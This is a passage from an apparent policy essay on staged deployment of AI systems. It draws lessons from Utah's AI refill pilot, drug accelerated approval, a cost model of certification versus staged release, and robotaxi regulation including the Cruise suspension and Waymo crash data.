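The pilot also shows that a body that wants to stop a deployment may lack the power to do so. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot only after launch, and strongly recommended suspending it immediately. The state refused, arguing that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and pointing out that the board's role is advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*,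 2026).

The state had the better argument about the first stage, since suspending it would have prevented little harm. But the body most inclined to stop the pilot had no power to do so, and the body with that power also has a legal mandate to foster innovation. The two bodies have since set up a joint working group. An independent committee that could suspend a pilot until the state reviewed it would go further than the working group.

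### Early approval of drugs

Regulators have decades of experience allowing drugs into use before the evidence is complete. In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and colleagues proposed "adaptive licensing" in the journal *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics*. Under ordinary licensing, a drug goes from experimental to fully approved in a single step, and the number of patients taking it can jump from a few thousand to millions. Under adaptive licensing, the regulator would first license a drug for a small group, typically patients with the most to gain. Researchers would follow those patients, and the regulator would widen, narrow or withdraw the licence as evidence came in.

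The European agency began piloting a version of this in 2014. In the *BMJ* in 2016, critics including Courtney Davis and Joel Lexchin objected that companies often fail to complete the post-approval studies they promise, and that regulators find it hard to withdraw a drug once patients are taking it.

The American record on accelerated approval partly supports these critics. The FDA created this route in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then usually run a trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

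By 2022 the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, according to the inspector general of the US health department. Confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. By 2023, 29 had received regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46.

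A regulator that accepts uncertain drugs for dying patients should expect some to fail, so ten withdrawals are not in themselves a scandal. Several early HIV drugs approved this way saved many lives. The more serious problem is that removing a failed drug can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, with 11.0% giving birth before 35 weeks on Makena and 11.5% on placebo. The drug left the market only in 2023, after the company contested its removal.

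Accelerated approval falls short of a staged deployment in two ways. It doesn't cap how many patients get the drug, so doctors can prescribe it widely from the first day. And the company that runs the confirmatory trial has a motive to delay it, because the company can sell the drug until the trial fails. Wide availability also makes the trial harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. A hospital that gave every patient a new AI tool would likewise lose its comparison group.

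In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and made approvals easier to withdraw. For AI, this suggests starting the comparison before the first expansion and making permission lapse unless somebody renews it. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months at a time and lapse unless the state extends them, which it can do twice.

### Where the stages break down

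Staged deployment can fail when harm appears only after more people have been exposed. If a service takes on 20 new patients a day and a harmful reaction takes 60 days to appear, 1,200 more patients will have started treatment by the time staff see the first case. In 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. Although the trial was small, all six had received the antibody before the first became seriously ill, and all six suffered organ failure.

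When harm is delayed, the remedy is to stop taking new patients at the end of each stage until any harm to the last patient would have had time to appear. This is reasonable for delays of weeks or a few months, but for a cancer that takes five years to surface, it amounts to banning the system. Defenders of early use then usually propose tracking a surrogate measure that responds sooner, which is useful only to the extent that it predicts the harm.

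Some harms never appear in a pilot's data. In response to Utah's refill pilot, the American College of Physicians (ACP) warned that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. If the AI renews a blood-pressure pill and misses early heart failure, the renewal looks like a success. A state could look for such cases by linking the pilot to hospital records and comparing admissions with those of similar patients who get refills from a doctor. Where no such records exist, proof of safety has to come from another source before the AI is used.

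Under-reporting makes visible harm look rarer than it is. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. If only 6% of errors reach the monitor, a system that harms 5% of patients appears to harm 0.3%. In the earlier example of Wald's test, where a 5% rate was unacceptable, this system would have about an 80% chance of passing after 72 patients with no reported errors.

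A monitor can catch many more problems by contacting every patient than by waiting for complaints. Nolla's weekly check-ins should help if the company also follows up with patients who stop replying, since a patient with a bad rash may delete the app. Utah requires monthly reports from the companies and says it verifies the key figures. Verification matters because a company that has to report its own failures has a reason to define them narrowly.

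Stages can also end because time has passed or enough patients have taken part, but neither shows that the patients did well. Utah's stated policy is that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and the state seems to follow it, since Doctronic was still in its first stage seven months after launch. However, a fixed term creates pressure, because a company that spends most of it in the first stage has little time left to show any benefit. Doctronic's 12-month term began when the state signed its agreement in October 2025, although the service launched only in January. Nolla's agreement avoids part of this problem by starting the term at launch.

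The requirements of a later stage may also weaken. The signed agreement with Doctronic requires physicians to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that stage. If that is correct, oversight would be much weaker than agreed when the AI first acts alone. Publishing every change to an agreement, with the reason for it, would make it harder to weaken the requirements without public notice.

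A pilot can also expand to new uses before there is enough evidence to support them. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of this "scope creep". Nolla's chief medical adviser already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A sound rule would return each new drug or age group to the first stage. Doctronic moves toward this by keeping a separate count for each group of medications.

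Finally, some people can't refuse to take part. Pedestrians never agree to share the road with a robotaxi, whereas Utah's patients sign up for the AI and can ask for a human physician at any time. American rules for emergency research offer a partial remedy. Since 1996 they have allowed trials on patients who can't consent, such as people unconscious after an accident, if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the trial could directly benefit the patients. Researchers must consult the community beforehand, announce the trial publicly and have an independent committee monitor it.

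Similar rules for AI would at least stop a company from deciding alone that strangers should bear the risk. Consultation is still weaker than consent, and it is easier to accept when the people at risk also stand to gain. Pedestrians might be safer if robotaxis turn out to drive better than people, but a defendant kept in jail because of a faulty risk score gets no such benefit and can't opt out of the test.

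## Choosing between certification, stages and open release

An authority that decides how an AI system enters use can approve one that is worse than present practice (a false approval) or reject one that is better (a false rejection). Certification and staged deployment both reduce false approvals, but certification makes everyone wait for the evidence, while staged deployment gathers it by letting a few people use the system first. Fairly simple arithmetic shows when each is the better choice.

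### A model of the choice

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to use a diagnostic program, and let

- N be the number of future cases
- p be the probability that the program is worse than the baseline
- B be the average gain per case if it is better
- L be the average loss per case if it is worse
- a be the chance of false approval, if the program is worse
- b be the chance of false rejection, if the program is better
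- D be the number of cases that doctors handle without the program while somebody certifies it
- n be the number of cases in the first stage of a staged deployment.

Gains and losses are relative to the baseline, so a case that doctors handle alone counts as zero. B and L are averages over all cases, including the many in which the program makes no difference.

If the hospitals release the program to everyone at once, the expected value is

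N[(1 − p)B − pL].

If they certify it first, they forgo D cases. After that, a better program enters use with probability 1 − b and a worse one with probability a, which gives

(N − D)[(1 − p)(1 − b)B − paL].

If they use stages, the first n patients get the program before anyone knows whether it is better, and the rest get it only if it passes:

n[(1 − p)B − pL] + (N − n)[(1 − p)(1 − b)B − paL].

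A stage and a certification test can have different values of a and b. If they teach equally well and D = n, the value of staging minus the value of certifying is n[(1 − p)B − pL]. Staging therefore wins exactly when

(1 − p)B > pL.

In other words, it wins when the people in the first stage can expect to gain on average.

If N = 100,000, D = n = 5,000, p = 0.2, B = 1, a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the boundary between staging and certification is at L = 4.

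| Loss per case if the program is worse | Open release | Certification first | Staged deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L = 0.25** | 75,000 | 68,200 | 71,900 |
| **L = 2** | 40,000 | 66,500 | 68,500 |
| **L = 10** | −120,000 | 58,900 | 52,900 |
| **L = 100** | −1,920,000 | −26,600 | −122,600 |

Open release is best when L is below about 0.42, because the benefit lost by rejecting good programs is then greater than the harm that screening prevents. When L is above 72, even a program that passes this certification test is expected to do more harm than good, and the hospitals should not use it until they have a stricter test.

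At L = 2, staging beats certification by only 2,000, and this lead depends on good monitoring. If monitoring is so weak that a worse program has a 60% chance of passing the stage, the value of staging falls to 47,600. Certification is worth more than staging once the stage's chance of false approval exceeds about 10%, only twice that of the certification test.

At L = 10, certification is better by 6,000, but staging is better again once certification takes more than about 14,700 cases. If the hospitals see 200 cases a day, that is about 73 days of testing instead of 25.

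The formulas understate the value of open release because they assume that nobody withdraws a bad program. If an authority would find the fault and recall the program after 50,000 cases, open release is equivalent to a very large first stage and is worth 55,000 at L = 2.

They also overstate the value of staging, because they leave out anyone who waits for the program while the stage runs. Suppose the hospitals cap the program at 50 of their 200 daily cases. The stage then takes 100 days, during which doctors handle 15,000 other cases without the program. At L = 2, the value of staging drops to 58,000, and staging beats certification only if certification takes more than about 86 days. Shadow mode avoids this problem, since it can cover all 200 cases a day. Where shadow mode would reveal the errors that matter, it usually does so with the least loss.

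### The value of keeping a choice open

The idea that waiting has value comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, studied irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley. Suppose a dam has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of doing net damage of 10. Building it now is worth 2 on average. If a year of study would settle the question, waiting and then building only if the dam proves worthwhile is worth 6, minus the cost of the delay. Economists call the value of what can be learned by waiting "quasi-option value". It doesn't always justify waiting. In this example, building now is still right if the delay costs more than 4.

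This is probably the best argument for certification before use, but it depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original argument assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. The OECD likewise counts quasi-option value only if there is an opportunity to learn more. If people can discover a system's faults only by using it, they learn nothing about those faults by delaying its use for a year.

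Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this matters. In a version with a benefit of 1 per period, an AI system does damage d in each period with probability μ, and society gives the second period a weight of δ. Full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful, and society drops it if so. The total expected value is

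1 − μd + δ(1 − μ),

which is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)/(d + δ). (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) With d = 3 and δ = 0.9, adoption pays as long as the chance of harm is below 49%. Without any learning, it would pay only below 33%. So even someone who expects the first period to do more harm than good may have reason to go ahead.

If nobody can reverse adoption, then with the same numbers, full adoption at once is justified only when the chance of harm is below 21%. Above that, a partial start can be best. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also favor gradual adoption, slow at first and then faster, but in their model society learns as time passes, whether or not it uses the technology more. Whether learning requires more use depends on the fault. A hospital can find misread scans in its archive,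 but old scans can't show whether its radiologists will become careless.

In the hospital model, a stage that nobody can reverse has no value as a test because a bad result changes nothing. Then a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula for staging becomes the formula for open release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach the same conclusion in a more general model. When release is reversible, their regulator allows full release if uncertainty about harm is low, and otherwise requires a test with a limited number of users, followed by approval or withdrawal. When release is irreversible, the regulator can only allow or forbid it.

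Many systems fall in between because withdrawing them is possible but costly. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that reveal their effects only once under way and are costly to undo. It identifies conditions in which the regulator should commit in advance not to reopen its decision. In the hospital example, the hospitals have a 27% chance of withdrawing the program after the stage, rightly or wrongly. At L = 2, a withdrawal cost of more than about 7,400 would make staging worse than certification. This is a reason to keep the radiologists during the first stage.

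Guerreiro and colleagues also calculate how large the test should be, which the hospital model takes as given. Their formula is

κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ,

where κ is the number of users at which the test is certain to produce information. α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of getting information rises with the number of users. Λ is the expected future gain per person from a better-informed decision, divided by the expected net harm to each person in the test. With N = 100,000, κ = 10,000, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.1, the best test has 2,500 users. If the expected harm to each of them doubles, Λ falls to 0.05 and the best test has only 625. The chance of learning anything also falls, from 50% to 25%. Higher stakes therefore call for a smaller first stage, although a smaller stage is a weaker test.

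### How strict should the test be?

An authority can usually trade false approvals for false rejections by moving the pass mark. In the hospital model, it should approve the program when the evidence is at least

pL / [(1 − p)B]

times as likely to come from a better program as from a worse one. This ratio is 0.5 at L = 2 and 2.5 at L = 10. If test results follow a bell curve and the test is as informative as before, the best pass mark at L = 2 accepts an 11% chance of false approval and a 4.5% chance of false rejection. At L = 10 the figures are 3.8% and 12.5%. A uniform 5% limit on false approvals would be too strict in one case and slightly too lax in the other.

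Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, apply this kind of reasoning to drug approval. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. Isakov and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly.

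*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, explains the method. The researchers estimate the harm from each mistake using American data on the burden of each disease. They include the harm to trial participants who get an ineffective treatment, and they allow for the number of future patients, since a drug for 100,000 people should have a larger trial than one for 10,000. They then choose the trial size and approval threshold together to minimise the total expected harm. The 2015 version gives thresholds of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

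These figures depend on the researchers' starting probabilities and on how they value side effects, so nobody should copy them into a rule for software. The more useful finding is the general pattern that a deadly disease justifies a more lenient test when patients have no good alternative. An AI program that reads scans at night in a hospital with no radiologist is in a similar position to a drug for pancreatic cancer. The same program should face a stricter test if it would replace a good radiologist, even though the patients and possible errors are the same.

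Strict tests can also discourage companies from testing. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a company that pays for experiments before launch and a regulator that can withdraw the product afterwards. If a good product would benefit society far more than it benefits the company, the company stops experimenting too early. The regulator should then be more lenient in both approval and withdrawal than would otherwise be ideal. Peltzman's missing drugs may include some that companies abandoned for this reason.

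### Imperfect cars now or better ones later

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known estimate of the harm caused by waiting for a safer AI system. It compares allowing the sale of self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios the researchers examined, and in the long term in all of them.

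In one scenario, Americans can buy cars in 2020 that are 10% safer. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which delays their arrival until 2040. People adopt these cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

This was a forecast made in 2017, and its early scenario did not happen, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020. The argument against demanding perfection is still good, but it is much weaker against demanding proof, because the scenario assumes the cars are 10% safer. In the hospital model's terms, RAND set p to zero, so any delay is a pure loss. RAND noted that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver. Showing a 10% lower death rate from deaths alone would take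 more than 40 billion miles of driving, by the arithmetic in Kalra's earlier work with Paddock.

The late scenario also involves a delay of twenty years, so the comparison says little about whether to spend one more year on tests.

Unlike the hospital model, RAND's analysis accounts for the benefit of cars learning faster when they drive more. This could make early use worthwhile even if the first cars were barely better than human drivers. But a company may be able to get much of this experience from a few thousand supervised cars, which would favor stages over open release. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and said this did not influence the work.

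### What the averages leave out

The authority can use the hospital model even if p and L are guesses. The boundary between staging and certification is at p = B/(B + L), which is 33% at L = 2 and 9% at L = 10. An authority that thinks the chance of a worse program is between 10% and 25% can choose in both cases without a more precise estimate.

Disagreement about p is harder to deal with. At L = 10, a company that puts p at 5% expects each first-stage patient to gain 0.45, while a regulator that puts it at 20% expects each to lose 1.2. Guerreiro and colleagues show that making companies pay for the harm they cause doesn't solve this problem, because an overoptimistic company doesn't expect to pay. A regulator would have to adjust a tax on expected harm for each company's beliefs, and companies would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less. A compulsory test with a cap on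 users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the company believes. But Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by society's beliefs, so their result offers no protection against a regulator who is too pessimistic.

Another option is to improve the guesses about harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, examine whether companies or regulators should investigate harm, and conclude that it should mainly be whoever can do so at lower cost. In their model, the regulator can act only after the product is on the market. Under the best arrangement, it can ban a product without proof of harm only when the expected harm is very large.

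Figueroa and colleagues also find that rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently give companies no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, a company that discovers harm only gets fined. If it is large, the company can avoid a ban by revealing the harm, but the fines take all its profit. Certification changes these incentives because a company can't sell its product without finding something out. So does requiring the authority to assume the worse answer to any question the company can't answer.

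Catastrophic losses are a more serious problem for the model. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that general use of the program leads to a failure that causes a loss of 100 million in the model's units. The expected loss is 100,000, more than the whole value of staging or certification at L = 2. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only 1,000. No test on 5,000 cases could distinguish between these probabilities, so the answer depends on a number that nobody can check. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends rules that change with the evidence as the default for new technologies, but treats extreme risks as a separate feature that may need its own approach. For AI, that could mean staging every update and keeping enough staff to work without the program. But a small first stage limits the damage only until the deployment widens.

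The model also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. This is less troubling when (1 − p)B exceeds pL, because people in the first stage can then expect to be better off than under present practice. Otherwise, staging sacrifices them, on average, for the benefit of those who come later.

A deployment can be beneficial on average and still leave one group worse off. Suppose the system is a robotaxi, the cases are trips, and L = 2. If the robotaxi is better than human drivers, passengers get 0.7 of the gain and pedestrians 0.3. If it is worse, passengers bear 0.5 of the loss and pedestrians 1.5. Passengers can then expect to gain 0.46 per trip, while pedestrians can expect to lose 0.06. The total is still 0.40, so the recommendation under the model is a staged deployment that pedestrians would have good reason to refuse.

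### When stages may replace a certificate

These results suggest that an authority can let a staged deployment begin without a certificate if six conditions hold:

1. Governance is in place before the first case, and somebody who doesn't profit from the deployment can stop it. In the model of Henry and colleagues, an unregulated company launches at once and never withdraws, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.
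2. The company has already done the inexpensive tests that put nobody at risk, such as running the system on old records or in shadow mode.
3. Each group at risk can expect to gain, so that (1 − p)B is greater than pL for pedestrians as well as passengers. The authority's estimate of p counts, not the company's.
4. Harm appears, and somebody can trace it to the system, before the next stage begins. Otherwise the stage will let through far more bad systems than a certification test would.
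5. The authority can withdraw the system without great cost. Permanent harm to people doesn't rule out a stage, but it belongs in L at its full weight.
6. A single fault can't spread far beyond the people in the current stage.

When no harmless test can produce the evidence, an authority may have to relax the requirement that each group can expect to gain. The alternative to a stage is then to keep the system out, which is worth zero. At L = 10, the stage in the example is still worth 52,900 in total, although its first 5,000 patients can expect to lose. Researchers sometimes ask volunteers in drug trials to accept an expected loss, but imposing one on defendants in jail would be much harder to justify.

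An authority can also require both certification and a staged release. After the program passes the certification test, the chance that it is worse than the baseline falls from 20% to about 1.4%, so even at L = 10 the people in the first stage can expect to gain. If the stage catches errors independently of the test and is equally reliable, doing both is worth about 61,000, compared with 58,900 for certification alone. At L = 2, doing both is worth only 61,700, less than either method alone, because the second check rejects too many good programs.

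## Vehicle safety: harm that shows quickly

Robotaxi crashes are easy to see and trace, so driving should suit staged deployment better than most high-stakes uses of AI. The United States has tried something like it for several years, mostly without writing down what a company must show before each expansion.

### Nobody gives the software a driving test

Carmakers certify their cars against federal standards that cover equipment but not driving skill. NHTSA wrote these standards with human drivers in mind, as its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained in a March 2026 speech, *National AV Safety Forum*. The braking standard, for example, measures how far a car travels after someone presses a foot pedal with a given force.

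NHTSA can also act against defects that pose an unreasonable risk, even where no standard covers the technology. This power covers bad driving, but the agency mostly uses it once cars are on the road, through crash reports and recalls. Recalls work unusually well for robotaxis because the company typically owns the whole fleet and can update its software remotely, while an ordinary carmaker has to persuade owners to act. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven on while a stopped school bus's red lights were still flashing. Every affected car already had new software when the company filed the paperwork, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

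The states license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. Their requirements for robotaxi companies vary widely. Arizona requires a written statement that the cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. California requires a series of permits, most of them from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

| California permit | What it allows | What the company must do first |
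|---|---|---|
| **Testing with a driver (DMV)** | Tests with a trained person ready to take over | Train its drivers and show that it can pay $5 million in damages |
| **Driverless testing (DMV)** | Tests with nobody at the wheel, without fares | Set up a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
| **Deployment (DMV)** | Public use in stated places and conditions | Certify that it has tested the car and judges it safe there |
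| **Passenger service (Public Utilities Commission)** | Carrying the public and, with the right permit, charging fares | Hold the matching DMV permit and submit a passenger safety plan |

This is roughly a staged deployment, with governance in place from the first test. But it has not required companies to reach a measured result before moving to the next stage. Draft rules that the DMV published in 2025 set a minimum of 50,000 test miles per stage for cars, which is better than no minimum but too few to show much about injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average human driver would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one.

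### Cruise and the power to stop

In 2023 California used its power to stop a robotaxi company, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. Cruise had been getting progressively broader permits since 2020, and on 10 August the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

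On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It left the permit for testing with a driver in place and set no date for lifting the suspension. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November. General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

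The power to stop deployment worked. A state agency took Cruise, a well-funded company, off the road within about three weeks. This caused little disruption because Cruise had only a few hundred cars in the city and few people depended on them.

But the DMV needed most of those weeks to find out what had happened. It said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the car's initial stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. A duty to report harm is much less useful if the company chooses what to describe, so an authority should automatically get the raw recording of any serious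 crash.

Earlier in 2023, Cruise had published figures showing that its cars crashed less often than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. The figures may well have been right, but they could not have revealed a fault that mattered only when a person was already under the car.

### Service first, standard later

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In July 2022 it claimed to have certified the car under every federal standard. NHTSA investigated and reported several apparent failures in December 2024, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). In August 2025 the agency let Zoox use the cars for demonstrations on condition that it withdrew its claims of compliance. The company gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and on 30 July 2026 NHTSA cleared it to charge for them, subject to state and local approval.

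NHTSA's formal decision (2026) exempted the car from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, which makes 5,000 in all. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), however, gave 2,500 as the total. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and NHTSA can change the terms or withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems (Aletihad, 2026).

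These conditions come closer to staged deployment than anything the federal government had previously imposed on a commercial robotaxi. But NHTSA could attach them because the car lacks equipment that the standards require, not because its driving was untested. The exemption statute sets the limit of 2,500 cars a year, regardless of how well they drive. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo needs no exemption and faces no federal limit on the size of its fleet.

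The Department of Transportation's national strategy of 3 September 2026 doesn't change this. It creates no binding duties and keeps the existing division between federal and state powers, as Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. The department does say that a traffic offence by an automated car may also be evidence of a defect, which would let NHTSA act on a ticket before anyone gets hurt. It also promises to work on the first federal standard for driving competency, starting with an advance notice seeking public comment on what the standard should contain.

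NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an arm of the engineering society SAE to develop that competency standard. Morrison, in *SAE ATS Keynote*, said that the consortium should produce standards in its first year, which the agency would use to write a rule. He expects the first federal standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so the federal standards could arrive more than eight years after the service began. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, warned that the consortium must not replace binding rules, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

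Part of the delay is legal. A federal standard must be objective, practicable and repeatable, so that any laboratory testing the same car gets the same result. Morrison said in March that no government had yet managed to write such a test for driving. He may be right, but a standard can be useful without covering all of driving. NHTSA could start with a few situations that every robotaxi will meet, such as a school bus with its lights flashing, and add others later.

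### The United Nations rules

Other countries have chosen to review the evidence before sale without waiting for a perfect test. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving with much the same content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and a global technical regulation is for a group that also includes the United States and China. The United States voted for the global technical regulation, which commits it to consider the regulation for its own law but not necessarily to adopt it.

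According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary from the UN commission that hosts the forum, the maker must

- run a safety management system, meaning set procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design through to operation
- test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- write a safety case showing that the system can do the whole task of driving safely
- monitor the cars in service and report problems.

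Simulations, track tests and road tests make up for one another's weaknesses. A simulator can repeat a scene such as a child stepping out between parked cars a million times, but the scene is only as realistic as its model of the child. A track test shows how a real car brakes, but only in a staged scene. Road tests cover ordinary traffic, where dangerous situations are rare.

The drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Fixed tests work well for a brake, which has one job and stays the same for years. They work less well for a driving system, which changes with every update and meets too wide a variety of situations for a fixed set of tests to cover. An audit can instead examine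 how the company finds new hazards and what it does about them.

Morrison called the framework a starting point but "not nearly robust enough for US regulations", because it isn't specific enough. NHTSA was more favorable in a notice it published the next day, which described the rules as a global roadmap that could spare makers from repeating their safety work in each country. Morrison's objection has some force, because two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. But an imprecise review can still catch an obvious gap, such as a company that has never tested its cars near roadworks.

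Unlike self-certification, type approval lets an authority refuse a car before sale if the evidence is too weak. But countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept one another's approvals. When Switzerland asked whether Regulation No. 185's requirements for an authority's competence also apply to countries that receive an approved car, Britain answered that they apply only to the country that grants approval. A carmaker may therefore look for the most lenient competent authority.

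The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for driverless cars since 2022. They require an audit of the maker's safety management, tests, and reports on the cars in service. The rules limited each type to 1,500 cars a year, and member states decide where the cars may run. The EU's AI Act largely leaves vehicles to these rules.

Britain goes furthest in specifying who is responsible. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving car to have a company legally responsible for how it drives, and creates inspectors to investigate incidents. The cars must be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk or looking at a phone. The government planned to have the whole Act in effect in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

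China's delegate told the UN group that her country was writing a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Meanwhile, China has approved vehicles case by case. In December 2025, it allowed two models to drive themselves on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing, with a person ready to take over.

### What Waymo's miles show

The best evidence on how well robotaxis drive comes from deployment rather than from earlier tests. Waymo's public data hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the hub's percentages and differences.

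| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| **Airbag opened in any vehicle** | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| **Any reported injury** | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It adjusts that rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because a busy downtown has more crashes per mile than a suburb.

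The gap is far too large to be luck. With three serious crashes observed, the 95% range for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure of 58 is right, the true reduction is at least 85%.

The figure for human drivers is less certain than the figure for Waymo. More than half of the 58 expected serious crashes come from San Francisco, where the estimated human rate is about four times the rate in Phoenix. If the San Francisco estimate were twice as high as it should be, the total would fall to about 42, and Waymo would still have 93% fewer. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also assumes that 32% of those involving human drivers go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

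Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the list of crashes it used, so outsiders can recount them. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who thought the consistency across cities supported the conclusions. But the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* found no consensus on how to evaluate such vehicles.

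The choice of roads is a better objection. Waymo operates mostly in cities with mild winters, so the figures provide little evidence about its safety in snow. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so it can't be used to judge whether Waymo is safer than human drivers on them.

The hub also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. It leaves out a crash between two other cars trying to avoid a badly stopped Waymo, and it leaves out delays to ambulances. Morrison said in July that his agency had found a clear pattern of automated vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency crews, and had asked the whole industry to fix it. Even in driving, some harm happens without a crash, so a regulator has to collect reports from fire departments as well as from companies.

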